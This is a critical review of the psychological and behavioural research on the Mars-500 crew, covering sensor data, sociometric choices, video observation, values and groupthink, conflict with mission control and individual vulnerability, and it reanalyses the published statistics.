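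Sleep may also have contributed. A man asleep in his bedroom is usually away from the others, which affects five of the 15 pairs. Crewmember a napped more in the second half of the mission, and b, on a 25-hour cycle, regularly slept while the others were up. The index could therefore have fallen even if the other four saw as much of each other as before. Recalculating it using only the hours when all six were awake would show how much of the decline remains.

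Johannes and colleagues hoped such an index could warn a crew that its members were drifting apart. On day 470 the index reached its lowest point in more than 100 days. A forecasting model that used only data up to that day predicted a recovery, and its predictions were good for the next three or four days. This is a weak test, because an unusually low value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

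The team also tested whether the three Russians, as hosts, kept apart from their three foreign guests. It ran the same statistical model twice on the data from day 15, and one run gave a highly significant difference (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) while the other gave no significant difference (p = 0.405). The researchers suspected that the crew was too small for the method or that they had chosen an unsuitable starting assumption. Either way, the sensor study provides no evidence for or against national cliques.

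### Was time together a sign of friendship?

Two men can spend hours in the same room because they like each other or because the timetable put them there. To find out which, the team used a questionnaire by Alla Vinokhodova, Vadim Gushin and others at IBMP. About once a month, each man chose the crewmates with whom he would most like to go on his next mission and his next holiday. The researchers gave two points to his first choice, one to his second and none to the others. They used the same scoring for the crewmates he had spent the most time with, then compared the two sets of scores.

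The whole day's sensor data showed no relationship. The researchers then limited the comparison to the afternoon and early evening, and to periods when the men's wrist sensors showed that they were active. In this analysis, 37 of 152 correlations were significant, about 24 per cent, while chance alone would produce around eight. The restriction was reasonable because the work schedule largely determined who met whom in the morning, but trying several versions of an analysis makes a chance match more likely. If free time together mainly reflected friendship, it should also have matched the holiday choices clearly better than the mission choices, but the difference was slight.

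The comparison with video of the crew's breakfasts was no more convincing. The index correlated at 0.32 with the number of interactions at breakfast and at 0.23 with their duration. The team called both correlations highly significant, but it had filled in the gaps between measurements to get a value for every day. This turned 89 days of sensor data and fewer than 40 breakfasts into roughly 500 data points. With 37 separate breakfasts, a correlation of 0.32 would be borderline significant and one of 0.23 would not be significant. The correlations for individual men were close to zero for b, e and f and no higher than 0.17 for the others.

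The team acknowledged that even its significant correlations explained only a modest part of the variation. The sensor data are therefore a poor guide to how the men got on, though they are good evidence of how much time the men spent near each other.

### The men who were seldom named

Basner and colleagues asked each man which two crewmates he had communicated with most. The answers centred on crewmembers d and c, while only one man named f and nobody named a.

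This is less striking than it sounds. Each man gave only two names, so someone could come third on everyone else's list and still go unmentioned. If all six had chosen at random, there would have been a 42 per cent chance that at least one man was left out. The men were also summing up seventeen months from memory, and they were asked how often they had talked, not whom they liked.

The two central men, crewmembers c and d, had by far the highest vigour scores in the crew, averaging 77.0 and 72.2 out of 100, while nobody else averaged more than 48.8. Their energy may have made them better company, or they may have stayed energetic because they had good company. Despite his high vigour, c rated himself almost as tired as f.

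Basner and colleagues thought unusual sleeping hours were probably one reason the others seldom mentioned a and b. This is plausible for b, but a's sleep was out of sync with the crew's for only about a quarter as long as b's, and a was still the only man nobody named. Sleeping hours do not explain f's position either, because he slept at night like most of the crew.

The sensor data make a's case more puzzling. On the days that Johannes and colleagues show as examples, a and d were one of the pairs that spent the most time together. Apparently, a was often near d, one of the most central men in the crew, yet d did not name him. They may have worked side by side without saying much, or d may have talked more with two others.

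Crew member a reported almost no unhappiness or stress, which would be surprising if the others had excluded him. He may have played down his feelings, but the evidence better fits a quiet man who was content with his own company. It is harder to say what happened to crew member f. He was tired and stressed and reported many of the crew's conflicts, so he may have avoided the others, or they may have avoided him.

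To distinguish withdrawal from exclusion, researchers would need to know who approached whom and who turned away. Moreno's method also asked people whom they would reject, information that a proximity sensor cannot record. The video recordings could have helped if researchers had noted who tried to start each conversation and who ignored the attempt.

### Breakfast on film

Carole Tafforin, who runs a research group in Toulouse that studies human behaviour by observing it directly, filmed the crew at breakfast every two weeks and in a group discussion once a month. She classed looking at another man as a visual interaction, handing him something as an object interaction, and touching him as a body interaction. She also counted smiles, laughs and "collateral acts", which are small movements with no obvious purpose, such as scratching one's nose, that she regards as signs of stress.

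*The Mars-500 crew in daily life activities* (Tafforin, 2012), an early report on the whole mission, described a narrow range of behaviour, mostly the men's own actions and glances at each other. Collateral acts were frequent. The men also used a common language that was not their own slightly more, which suggests some effort to include everyone.

*Confinement vs. Isolation as Analogue Environments for Mars Missions* (Tafforin, 2015) compares the Mars-500 crew with six men on the schooner *Tara*, which drifted through the Arctic ice for 507 days. The *Tara* crew were far from anyone else but could go outside. Tafforin analysed 15 minutes of each man's behaviour at each of ten meals, a total of 15 hours per crew. The Mars-500 recordings came from the first 145 days.

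The Mars-500 crew performed 4.6 acts a minute, compared with 3.0 on the *Tara*. They spent about twice as long on individual actions, such as moving or shifting position, and less time looking at each other or passing things. They also made more collateral acts, at 0.52 a minute. The two crews smiled and laughed about equally often. Tafforin concluded that confinement was more stressful than isolation, and that isolation brought people closer together.

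Her comparison cannot really support this. She filmed the *Tara* crew at dinner but the Mars-500 crew at breakfast, because she did not have permission to film them in the evening. People may well be less talkative and more fidgety in the morning than after a day's work. The rate of 0.52 a minute means about 470 collateral acts in 15 hours, and one restless man could have made a large share of them.

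Fidgeting may also be a sign of tiredness. Tafforin's later paper, *A Diversity–Distraction–Dependency System as a Positive Human Factor in Crews’ Interplanetary Missions* (2024), counts rubbing one's eyes as a collateral act and lists fatigue among the causes of such acts. Some of these breakfasts would have fallen when b's body clock favoured sleep, and f was short of sleep for most of the mission. The paper attributes the high share of collateral acts in Mars-500 (13 per cent of all behaviour) to the mission's length, but a later crew had a lower share over 240 days (7 per cent) than another crew had over 120 days (10 per cent).

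It is also unclear how often the filming coincided with the sensor measurements. *Complementary approaches to assess the crewmembers' behavioral profiles during Mars-500 experiment* (Tafforin and Johannes, 2013) describes both as taking place on the same Tuesdays. But Tafforin's comparison with the *Tara* used breakfasts filmed on Thursdays, when the men did not wear the sensors.

### Anxiety and popularity

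The IBMP psychologists and Tafforin also combined their data to compare questionnaires with video, because the men's view of their relationships could differ from how they behaved (Tafforin, Vinokhodova and colleagues, 2014, conference paper). The journal version, *Correlation of etho-social and psycho-social data from “Mars-500” interplanetary simulation* (Tafforin, Vinokhodova and colleagues, 2015), compared recordings of breakfasts and discussions with the men's monthly choices of companions. The researchers measured anxiety with the Lüscher test, in which a person ranks colours by preference.

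Men who talked more and showed more facial expression were more popular, both as workmates and as leisure companions. More anxious men talked less and were less popular as leisure companions. This could mean that anxiety makes people withdraw, that being left out makes them anxious, or that a third factor, such as poor sleep, causes both the anxiety and the withdrawal. A preference for certain colours is also a very indirect sign of anxiety.

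The American team's results do not fit this pattern well. Crewmember a, whom nobody named, gave the lowest possible answer to every question about tension throughout the mission. Crewmember e had the crew's highest tension score, but Basner and colleagues do not list him among the men the others seldom named. Both sets of results could be right, because talking to someone often is different from wanting to go on holiday with him. With six men, though, one or two unusual people can create or hide a correlation.

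### Values and groupthink

A crew that values harmony too much may seek agreement instead of questioning its decisions and considering alternatives, a tendency psychologists call groupthink. Gro Sandal of the University of Bergen and colleagues looked for signs of it in both the 105-day pilot and the 520-day study.

In *Personal values and crew compatibility*, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) describe the questionnaire they developed for the pilot. Its first part contains 21 short portraits of people, such as a man who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own way. The respondent rates from 1 to 6 how much each person is like him, and the researchers use the ratings to score ten values. The four most relevant here are benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one is in close contact with), self-direction (independence in thought and action), stimulation (a wish for novelty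 and challenge) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion).

In the other two parts, the men rated how much crew members differed on nine of the values and how much tension those differences caused. The researchers expected that if groupthink was developing, the men would see each other as more and more alike and report less tension over their differences.

In the 520-day study the men answered the questionnaire every month. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) found that they came to value tradition, benevolence and stimulation less and self-direction more. Over time, the men also attributed more tension to differences in benevolence. Sandal and Bye concluded that the crew had become less cohesive, roughly the opposite of groupthink.

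Sandal's earlier conference paper on the same mission, *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, gives a different impression. It reported that the men came to see each other as more alike on most values, and that most differences caused less tension over time. The crew were very reluctant to express negative feelings towards each other, and became more so near the end. By the research team's own criteria, these are signs of groupthink.

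The two accounts are partly compatible, since benevolence could have been an exception to the general decline in tension. But they list different changes in the men's own values. The conference paper reports a marked decline in achievement and tradition, while the summary of the 2015 article mentions changes in tradition, benevolence and stimulation. The journal article deserves more weight because it is the later and fuller analysis, though the disagreement suggests that the results depend on how one analyses six sets of answers.

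| | 105-day pilot | 520-day study |
|---|---|---|
| Values that became less important | Achievement, benevolence, universalism | Tradition, benevolence, stimulation (2015 article) |
| Values that became more important | None significantly | Self-direction (2015 article) |
| Differences that caused more tension | Hedonism, benevolence, tradition | Benevolence (2015 article) |
| How the men saw each other | If anything, less alike | More alike on most values (conference paper) |

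Neither account shows that the men's values converged. If all six came to care less about tradition by the same amount, the average would fall but the differences between them would remain. The men did feel that they had become more alike. Sandal and colleagues point out that this perceived similarity probably matters more for cohesion, while actual similarity probably matters more for how well a crew solves problems.

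The questionnaire also did not record how the crew made decisions. Reluctance to express negative feelings towards a crewmate may just be tact when the men cannot avoid each other for seventeen months. It becomes groupthink only if they also keep quiet about a bad plan. Researchers could test this by giving a crew a seriously flawed plan and seeing whether anyone objects.

### What caused tension in the pilot

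Interviews after the pilot show how a difference in values could turn into a quarrel. Two men disliked the prescribed food so much that they lost a good deal of weight, and around day 45 the organisers gave them a different diet. The two tried to eat separately because, one recalled, "other crew members looked at us with hungry eyes". Tension over hedonism (the value placed on pleasure) and benevolence rose afterwards. Sandal and colleagues thought resentment at the special treatment might have been one cause.

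The pilot crew fell into three pairs, and in two of them the men had different nationalities. The men in one pair both valued pleasure, and those in another valued tradition and conformity. Members of that pair had disputes with the others over written instructions, cleaning and the coordination of work. Shared values may have brought these men together, but the researchers looked for similarities after they knew who the pairs were. With ten values to compare, they were likely to find some.

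Tension over values rose most in the last 35 days, when the crew had more freedom to plan its own work and a 20-minute delay in each direction made contact with mission control harder. Even so, most of the men described the atmosphere as calmer. The researchers suggested that differences within the crew may become more noticeable when outside pressure falls. The pilot study was also nearing its end, so its results cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of time.

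### Did the men care less about each other?

The decline in benevolence is the most consistent of these findings. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports it in the pilot study, in the 520-day study and among 12 cosmonauts on the International Space Station.

The evidence on self-direction is less clear. The 2019 comparison reports that it rose in both Mars simulations, but the original paper on the pilot reports a non-significant fall (a correlation with time of −0.61). The 2019 comparison also links tension most consistently to differences in self-direction, hedonism and stimulation, rather than benevolence.

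The men's benevolence scores may have fallen even if they cared about their crewmates as much as before. The pilot's ten average scores add up to almost zero, which suggests that the team measured each value relative to a man's other values. If it scored the 520-day answers in the same way, the drop in benevolence could partly reflect a rise in self-direction.

The men may also have become franker. Before or early in a mission, a volunteer has good reason to present himself as helpful and considerate, but after a year he may no longer bother. According to ESA, Sandal's project was meant to compare the men's values with their mood, sleep and cortisol levels, which could help show whether benevolence fell most in the men who were tired or unhappy.

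The interviews after the 520 days suggest that at least some men were less content than their weekly answers implied. Several told Sandal and Bye about low mood, low energy and heightened sensitivity in the last quarter. Yet the crew's average vigour score on the weekly mood questionnaire was highest in that quarter. The men also said they had organised social events and immersed themselves in their work to relieve the monotony, so they still made an effort to spend time together, even if they had grown less close.

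## Conflict with mission control

On the weekly questionnaires, the six men reported conflict with mission control 41 times and conflict with each other only 8 times. Crewmembers e and f filed most of these reports. Mission control may have given the crew good reason to complain, but the men may also have redirected some of their irritation with one another towards mission control.

### From telephone calls to delayed messages

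In the first weeks the crew could talk to mission control by telephone. From day 54 to day 470, the organisers delayed all messages to imitate the time a radio signal would take to travel to Earth. Basner and colleagues report delays from 8 seconds to 12 minutes 16 seconds. The longest came on day 351, 78 days after the simulated departure from Mars, because the simulated spacecraft was still moving away from Earth. A crew member who asked mission control a question that day waited at least 24 and a half minutes for the answer.

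Ordinary conversation was impossible under these conditions, so the crew and the controllers recorded video messages with laptop webcams. *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500* (Gushin, Shved and colleagues, 2012) reports that recording a video was quicker than writing and let the men show a detail instead of describing it. The two sides settled supplies, schedules and experiments by video, then confirmed them in writing. Video also let the men express negative emotions to the controllers. For family and friends they preferred e-mail, which was more private.

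Gushin and colleagues date the communication delay from day 35 to day 490. Basner and colleagues give a shorter period, which is probably correct. Their dates come from ESA's timeline, and shortly before the delay ended, ESA announced that live contact would return on 15 September 2011, which was day 470.

Some sources give longer delays. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity*, the study that used belt sensors, and *Adaptation of the Main Peripheral Artery and Vein to Long Term Confinement* both put the Mars-500 delay at up to 20 minutes. This can't be the round trip, which reached 24 and a half minutes. Both papers are about physiology and mention the delay only in passing, so they may have used a figure for the 105-day pilot or for Mars itself. The pilot's delay was 20 minutes each way, which *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission* (Kanas, Harris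 and colleagues, 2010) gives as 40 minutes. *Opportunities and Challenges of Promoting Scientific Dialog* puts the one-way delay to Mars itself at about 4 to 22 minutes, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. The delays of more than 37 minutes mentioned in *Cognitive Neuroscience in Space* must be for the round trip.

For a week in April 2011, the crew set its own schedule and the organisers cut off contact, blaming a simulated solar storm. The crew received no written messages, videos, personal letters or news, according to ESA's *Total isolation for Mars500* (2011). Only an emergency line and the monitoring cameras stayed on. The men knew about the blackout in advance. ESA dates its start to 18 April (day 320), but Basner and colleagues list a week-long autonomy drill starting on 25 April (day 327). A week that began on 18 April would have ended on the 25th, so one source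 may give the drill's end date as its start.

### What the 49 reports count

Basner and colleagues counted one conflict for each weekly form on which a man reported a current conflict or one in the past seven days. Their paper does not define "conflict", so a sharp exchange about the timetable may have counted for one man and not for another.

The totals therefore count weekly reports of conflict, not individual quarrels. A man who argued with the ground five times in one week added one to the total, while a dispute that lasted three weeks could add three. If all six men fell out with mission control over the same decision, they added six. A quarrel between two crewmates would produce two reports if both men considered it a conflict, so the eight reports from within the crew may represent four quarrels or fewer.

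The men reported conflict with mission control on 9.2 per cent of the 444 forms they filled in, and conflict with a crewmate on 1.8 per cent. Basner and colleagues found no sign of serious unresolved conflict in their data or in the interviews after the mission.

Conflict with mission control was most frequent during the 30 days at Mars. The paper gives 23 reports before this period and 12 after it, which leaves 6 for the period itself.

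| Period | Mission days | Reports of conflict with mission control | Reports per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stay at Mars | 1–243 | 23 | 2.8 |
| At Mars | 244–273 | 6 | 6.0 |
| After the stay at Mars | 274–520 | 12 | 1.5 |

These are small numbers. Even if the reports were independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. They were not independent, because most came from the same two men and one dispute could produce several reports. The peak at Mars is based on six reports, though the crew's messages also provide evidence of it.

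Most of the conflict with mission control involved only two of the six men. Crewmember e accounted for 51 per cent of the conflicts and f for 34 per cent. These percentages don't match any whole numbers out of 49, but they match 24 and 16 out of 47, or 21 and 14 out of 41. The team probably counted a week once if a man reported both kinds of conflict in it. If so, e reported conflict in 21 to 24 of his 74 weeks and f in 14 to 16, while the other four men reported it on only six or seven of their 296 forms.

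### What the crew told the ground

Psychologists at IBMP, including Dmitry Shved and Vadim Gushin, studied the crew's messages with content analysis, sorting statements into categories and counting them. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with more than 20 categories. Some cover practical matters, such as problems, requests and time, and others cover ways of coping with stress. The researchers regard trust, planning and humour as effective ways of coping, and confrontation, mistrust and sarcasm as ineffective.

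In Mars-500, the crew communicated less with mission control as the months passed, mentioned fewer needs and problems, and made more decisions on its own. The landing interrupted this trend. Basner and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Shved and colleagues, which found that the crew communicated more and made more negative and critical statements around that time. This supports the peak in the questionnaires. However, a crew that sends more messages will usually make more critical statements, even if its typical message is no more negative.

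Supolkina and colleagues report that during and after the blackout in April, the men could not get a quick response to their opinions, and mistrust grew. Both sides became less satisfied with their contact with each other and based decisions on what they assumed about the other side. Mission control sometimes knew too little about the situation on board to give practical advice.

This is hard to reconcile with the questionnaires, on which the men reported conflict about half as often after the stay at Mars as before it (12 reports, down from 23). The most likely explanation is that they argued less because they had less contact with mission control, since men who no longer ask for help have less to argue about with the people who would provide it. The drop is therefore poor evidence that relations with the ground improved.

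Communication also declined in SIRIUS-19, a later IBMP study in which a crew spent 120 days in the same facility on a simulated flight to the Moon. The crew could use the telephone during the first and last ten days. In between, communications were delayed by five minutes in each direction. Supolkina and colleagues recorded 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days, but only 34 calls totalling 77 minutes in the last ten. The number of video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end, with a temporary rise around the simulated landing, as in Mars-500.

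Supolkina and colleagues interpret the decline mainly as adaptation, since people who have learned their jobs need less advice. But bad relations can also reduce communication, so message counts alone cannot show why a crew is talking less. *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?* (Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues, 2018) describes "psychological closing", in which a crew under strain talks to the ground less, raises fewer issues and becomes more selective about whom it talks to. The paper mentions two cosmonauts on a Salyut station who did not report a fire on board because they wanted to avoid panic on the ground.

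### More freedom for the crew

The 105-day pilot tested the effects of giving a crew more autonomy. For the first ten weeks, mission control planned the work and talked to the men in real time. The crew then had five weeks of greater freedom and delayed messages. Kanas and colleagues gave weekly questionnaires to the six men and to 18 people who monitored them from outside. During the last five weeks, the crew reported better mood and more self-direction, and still achieved the mission's goals. The people outside became more anxious and less sure of their roles.

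The crew's averages hid differences between its two Europeans and four Russians. The Europeans' mood worsened more when autonomy increased, and they rated their own performance lower on all four measures. The Russians rated theirs higher but felt a greater rise in work pressure.

Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2010), in *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission*, found a similar split in the pilot crew's daily written reports. After contact was restricted, two men wrote longer reports, mentioned their needs more often and were in a better mood. Two others wrote less, their mood worsened and their cortisol levels rose.

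The change came late in the pilot and at the same time as the delay, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in mood was due to autonomy. However, Kanas had run several simulations of this kind, and *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions* (Kanas, 2011) reports that high autonomy was generally safe and feasible.

ESA also described the blackout in Mars-500 positively, comparing the week to a holiday from tight control and saying that the men organised their lives very well. ESA was a partner in the project, so it was hardly neutral. Its account is still compatible with the mistrust that Supolkina and colleagues describe, because the men could have enjoyed a week without instructions and then resented mission control more when the instructions resumed.

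### Did the men take out their frustration on the ground?

Displacement means directing anger at someone other than the person who caused it. A man who is annoyed with a crewmate may keep quiet because they have to go on living together, and quarrel with a controller instead. *Cognitive Neuroscience in Space* reports evidence that crews on Mir and the International Space Station sometimes displaced tension onto mission control. Displacement was also a theme in *Living on the edge* (Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues, 2022), which drew on interviews with 24 people about life at polar stations, in simulated space missions and on polar treks. One of them had taken part in Mars-500.

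Sandal found the Mars-500 crew very reluctant to express negative feelings towards each other, which gave them a motive to displace those feelings onto mission control. The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 among themselves. That difference is consistent with displacement, but it could also mean that the men had more disagreements with mission control.

The timing of the quarrels is a better test of whether the crew displaced tension among themselves onto mission control. If they did, the quarrels should have increased as that tension rose. Sandal and Bye concluded that the crew became less cohesive as the mission went on, yet reports of conflict with the ground became rarer. This is only moderate evidence against displacement, because the men also had less contact with the controllers and so fewer chances to quarrel with them.

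The pilot gives mixed evidence on whether its crew used mission control as an outlet for tension. If they did, restricting contact should have increased tension within the crew. Tension over values did rise while contact was restricted, but most of the men found the atmosphere calmer, and the crew's mood improved.

Displacement also does little to explain who reported conflict. Crewmembers e and f reported most of the conflicts with crewmates as well as most of those with mission control, so they evidently did not displace all of their conflict onto mission control. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only eight reports of conflict between crewmates.

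### Did mission control give them cause?

One would expect the men to have more conflict with mission control than with each other, even if everyone was reasonable. Each man had only five crewmates to fall out with, while mission control was a whole organisation that told him what to do. It also had a lot to manage, including a timetable that had to fit in 91 experiments.

The peak at Mars supports this explanation, because a difficult operation creates practical disagreements however well the crew gets on. The crew was split in two at the time, and the men were more tired than before and exchanged more messages with the ground. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) reports that communication with the ground also varied with workload and stress on the International Space Station.

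Some evidence suggests that how mission support treats a crew also matters. Goemaere and colleagues studied the six volunteers on the first HI-SEAS mission, a four-month Mars simulation in Hawaii in 2013. For the last eight weeks, the volunteers filled in weekly questionnaires, which covered whether mission support seemed to respect their autonomy, for example by offering choices and giving reasons for requests. Crewmembers tended to feel freer in weeks when they felt that it did. In weeks when they felt freer, they accepted instructions more willingly, were less defiant and cooperated better with the ground.

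This study compared people with themselves from week to week, so lasting differences in temperament cannot explain the result. But the researchers relied on the crew's impressions of how mission control communicated, so a passing mood could explain it. Someone who has had a good week may rate everything more favourably, including the tone of the messages.

In roughly the reverse of displacement, a decision on the ground can create tension between crewmates, as the special diet for two men in the pilot study apparently did.

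The Mars-500 questionnaire did not cover what the conflicts were about, so it cannot show whether mission control was at fault. Basner and colleagues still recommended that controllers take a greater part in pre-mission training, and suggested that giving the crew more autonomy might reduce conflict.

### Was it safer to criticise people outside?

A man who offended a crewmate had to go on living with him for months, whereas a controller was outside the hatch and could not interrupt during the communication delay. The men may also have hesitated to report quarrels with each other on a form, because the selectors had wanted good team workers. If so, the eight reports understate the conflict within the crew, even if every complaint about mission control was justified.

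This is plausible, and Sandal's finding about unexpressed feelings supports it as much as it supports displacement. But criticising the ground was also risky, since the crew depended on it and some of the men worked in space programmes. Complaints also did not increase as the imaginary ship got farther away. The communication delay was only two minutes in each direction in September 2010, according to ESA's *105 days in isolation and counting for 400 more*. It peaked in May 2011, during the period when the men reported conflict least often. Physical separation may have made criticism easier from the first day, but the delay apparently added little.

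### Why mainly two men?

All six men dealt with the same mission control, yet four of them hardly ever reported a conflict. People may differ in how much friction they tolerate before they call it a conflict. Crewmember e may have reported more because he was unusually candid and in low spirits. Candour is a less convincing explanation for f, who scored high for social desirability, but he had insomnia, which may have made him short-tempered. Crewmembers e and f were also the most stressed and physically exhausted men in the crew. Stress could have made them quarrelsome, but repeated quarrels could also have added to their stress.

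Cosmonauts on the International Space Station differ in similar ways. *Style Features in Communication of the Crews With Mission Control* (Yusupova, Shved and colleagues, 2021) identifies three main communication styles among them: "computing", "blaming" and "placating". Those who favoured the calm, matter-of-fact computing style were mostly stable people with good self-control.

In the SIRIUS-19 crew, only members with low anxiety criticised mission control or made requests of it. Those with medium anxiety did neither, and made more statements about controlling themselves. This is almost the opposite of Mars-500, where the most stressed men reported the most conflict. Both findings could be right, because telling mission control that it has made a mistake takes more confidence than reporting conflict on a confidential form. Someone can also criticise mission control without regarding this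 as a conflict.

Crewmembers e and f may also have had jobs that required more contact with mission control. The published data do not include the men's roles, so readers cannot check this.

Real friction and individual differences together explain the reports best. The work gave the crew some cause for annoyance, especially around the landing, and e and f either felt it more strongly or were readier to call it a conflict. Displacement may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the published data. The weekly forms could test this better. Displacement would be more likely if e and f tended to report conflict with mission control in weeks when other measures showed tension within the crew. If their reports instead followed timetable changes or failed experiments, mission control's management would be the likelier cause.

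## How stable the differences were and whether they could have been predicted

Four of the six men had some lasting problem with sleep, attention or mood, and two seemed unaffected. Basner and colleagues thought most of these reactions were personal traits that had appeared early, so a much shorter trial might show who is vulnerable. Some of the differences were stable throughout the mission, but the evidence that anyone could have predicted them is much weaker.

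### Six profiles

The table gives the main results for each man. The figure in brackets is his average rating of his own vigour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Crewmember | Activity (vigour) | Sleep | Errors per attention test | Mood | Conflict reports | Named as a main contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Below d (41) | Longest, with naps | 0.5 | No complaints | Few or none | By nobody |
| b | Below d (49) | 25-hour cycle | 0.4 | Content, some confusion | Few or none | Less than c or d |
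| c | Below d (77) | Regular | 0.7 | Not depressed, but tired | Few or none | Often |
| d | Highest (72) | Regular | 0.8 | Content | Few or none | Often |
| e | Below d (22) | Regular hours, rated poor | 1.3 | Depressive symptoms | About half of all | Less than c or d |
| f | Among the lowest (29) | Shortest, insomnia | 5.6 | Stressed and tired | About a third | By one man |

Basner and colleagues concluded that only c and d showed neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress. They counted a as affected because of his naps, b because of his 25-hour cycle, e because of his depressive symptoms, and f because of his insomnia and poor attention.

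The description fits crewmember d well but is too favourable to c, who rated himself almost as tired as f and reported far more stress and mental fatigue than a or b. He was under some strain and apparently coped well with it.

It is also debatable whether a belongs among the affected men. He slept for more than ten hours on 12.2 per cent of days and b on 12.6 per cent, compared with an average of 1.7 per cent for the others. Such long sleep would be a problem on a mission that needs everyone awake at the same time. But a made few errors, was happy with his sleep and reported no distress, so there is little sign that confinement harmed him.

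The number of unaffected men therefore depends on the definition. It is three if a's naps are disregarded, but only d qualifies if c's tiredness counts as distress. Basner and colleagues also write that c and d were the only men whose sleep did not change in length, timing or quality, yet d gained slightly more sleep over the mission than f lost.

The men also differed in how much weight they lost. One lost 21 kilograms and the other five lost between 1 and 11, according to research that Yuan and colleagues cite.

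### Measuring stability

For each of the 16 self-report scales, Basner and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in the answers that came from lasting differences between the men:

ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The between-person variance measures how far apart the men's averages were, and the within-person variance measures how much each man's answers fluctuated around his own average. The ICC would be 1 if the men differed but each gave the same answer every week, and 0 if they all had the same long-run average and only their weekly answers varied.

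The 16 intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) averaged 0.55, so lasting differences between the men accounted for 55 per cent of the variation on average. Mental fatigue had the highest ICC (0.788), followed by vigour (0.772) and unhappiness (0.753). The ICC for the Beck depression score was 0.679. Five scales were below 0.4, including tension (0.322), anger (0.293) and workload (0.211).

One man can produce a high ICC. Suppose five men score zero every week and the sixth averages m with a standard deviation of s. The variance between men and the variance within men then both come from the sixth man, and the ICC is roughly m² / (m² + s²). Crewmember e's depression score averaged 12.1, and its standard error of 0.9 over 74 weeks implies a standard deviation of about 7.7. These figures alone give an ICC of about 0.71, close to the published 0.679. The published value therefore shows that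 e scored well above zero in most weeks, but gives almost no information about whether the other five differed from one another.

Crewmember e also scored highest on the depression scale of the Profile of Mood States, but that scale's ICC was only 0.251 because his answers on it fluctuated more relative to his average.

Vigour is better evidence of lasting differences, because the men's averages were spread between 22 and 77. The crew fell into two groups on mental fatigue, with crewmembers a, b and d averaging less than 2 and c, e and f averaging between 32 and 44.

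Lasting differences in candour would also raise the ICC. A man who always marks the favourable end of the line gets a low and very stable score, however he feels. Candour probably does not explain the whole division over mental fatigue, since crewmember f reported a lot of it despite having one of the two highest scores for social desirability. People also develop habits when filling in forms. Crewmember b's total mood score typically varied by only about one point out of 100 from week to week. He may have had a very even temper or stopped thinking about the questions.

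The attention test does not have this problem. A rough calculation from the averages and standard errors published by Basner and colleagues gives an ICC of about 0.75 for the number of errors. Without f, the ICC falls to about 0.15, so the number of errors very reliably distinguished him from the other five men but showed little lasting difference among them. For daily hours of sleep, the same calculation gives only about 0.1, because each man's sleep varied by roughly one to two hours from day to day.

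Even a high ICC based on honest answers would not prove that the differences were personal traits, because each man had the same five companions and the same official role for 520 days. A stressful job or a bad relationship with a crewmate would raise a man's scores throughout the mission and appear in the ICC as a difference between people. To separate a man's character from his circumstances, researchers would have to study him on a second mission with a different crew.

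### Were there early signs?

Basner and colleagues wrote that most reactions, good and bad, appeared relatively early and then continued. They suggested that periods much shorter than 520 days might be enough to detect vulnerable people.

The men ranked in the same order by errors on the attention test in the last quarter as in the first, apart from an early tie between c and d. Crewmember b's sleep was also an early warning, because by the third week he was falling asleep after 4:00 in the morning.

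Early sleep duration would have been a misleading guide to long-term sleep problems. In the first quarter e slept even less than f, but by the last quarter e was sleeping more than c, while f's sleep had become shorter. A prediction based on sleep duration in the first 130 days would therefore have wrongly identified e as the man with the worst long-term problem. Crewmember a could easily have seemed unaffected, because he slept about as long as d in the first quarter (7.57 and 7.53 hours, respectively).

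Several problems also grew with time. Crewmember f's insomnia got worse, and in the second half of the confinement a's naps became longer and e reported more symptoms of depression. A short trial might have caught these problems in a mild form, but it could not have shown how serious they would become.

It is not clear how short such a trial could be. The first quarter of the mission was longer than the whole 105-day pilot study. Yuan and colleagues describe the pilot's effects as limited, with no change in the men's stress levels or sleep patterns. Perhaps none of those six men was vulnerable. But 105 days may also be too short for some of the problems to appear, in which case a trial of a few weeks would miss them too.

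Without a proper baseline, it is unclear whether f already slept poorly and reacted slowly before the mission or whether confinement caused these problems. A week of tests at home would have been enough to reveal existing problems, but only a trial in confinement could reveal problems that confinement caused. Early signs were inconsistent in the two or three days of sensor data from before the mission. Crewmember b was already going to bed late and napping, but a fell asleep at about 23:00 on both recorded nights, with no sign of his later sleep pattern.

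All six men had passed screening, but these problems still occurred. However, the mission had no psychiatric emergency, and screening may have kept out people who would have fared much worse. Nobody can check this because the rejected candidates did not take part.

Basner and colleagues also knew which men had developed problems, so they could look back for the first signs. A fair test would require researchers to define the warning signs before a mission, predict who would have trouble, and count false alarms as well as successes.

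### What four out of six can show

If four of six men are affected, the best estimate of the rate among similar men is 67 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 22 to 96 per cent, so the Mars-500 result is compatible with long confinement disturbing about a fifth of such men or nearly all of them. If the true rate were 22 per cent, a crew of six would include four or more affected men only about one time in forty, and if it were 96 per cent, a crew would include four or fewer about as rarely.

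The interval also depends on who counts as affected. If three of the six men do, it runs from 12 to 88 per cent, and if five do, it runs from 36 to almost 100 per cent. None of the six had a serious breakdown, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 46 per cent.

These calculations treat the men as six independent random draws from a larger group, but they were volunteers whom three agencies had selected, and they lived together. A man who is up all night may wake his neighbour, and a quarrel can spoil the whole crew's mood. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval shows.

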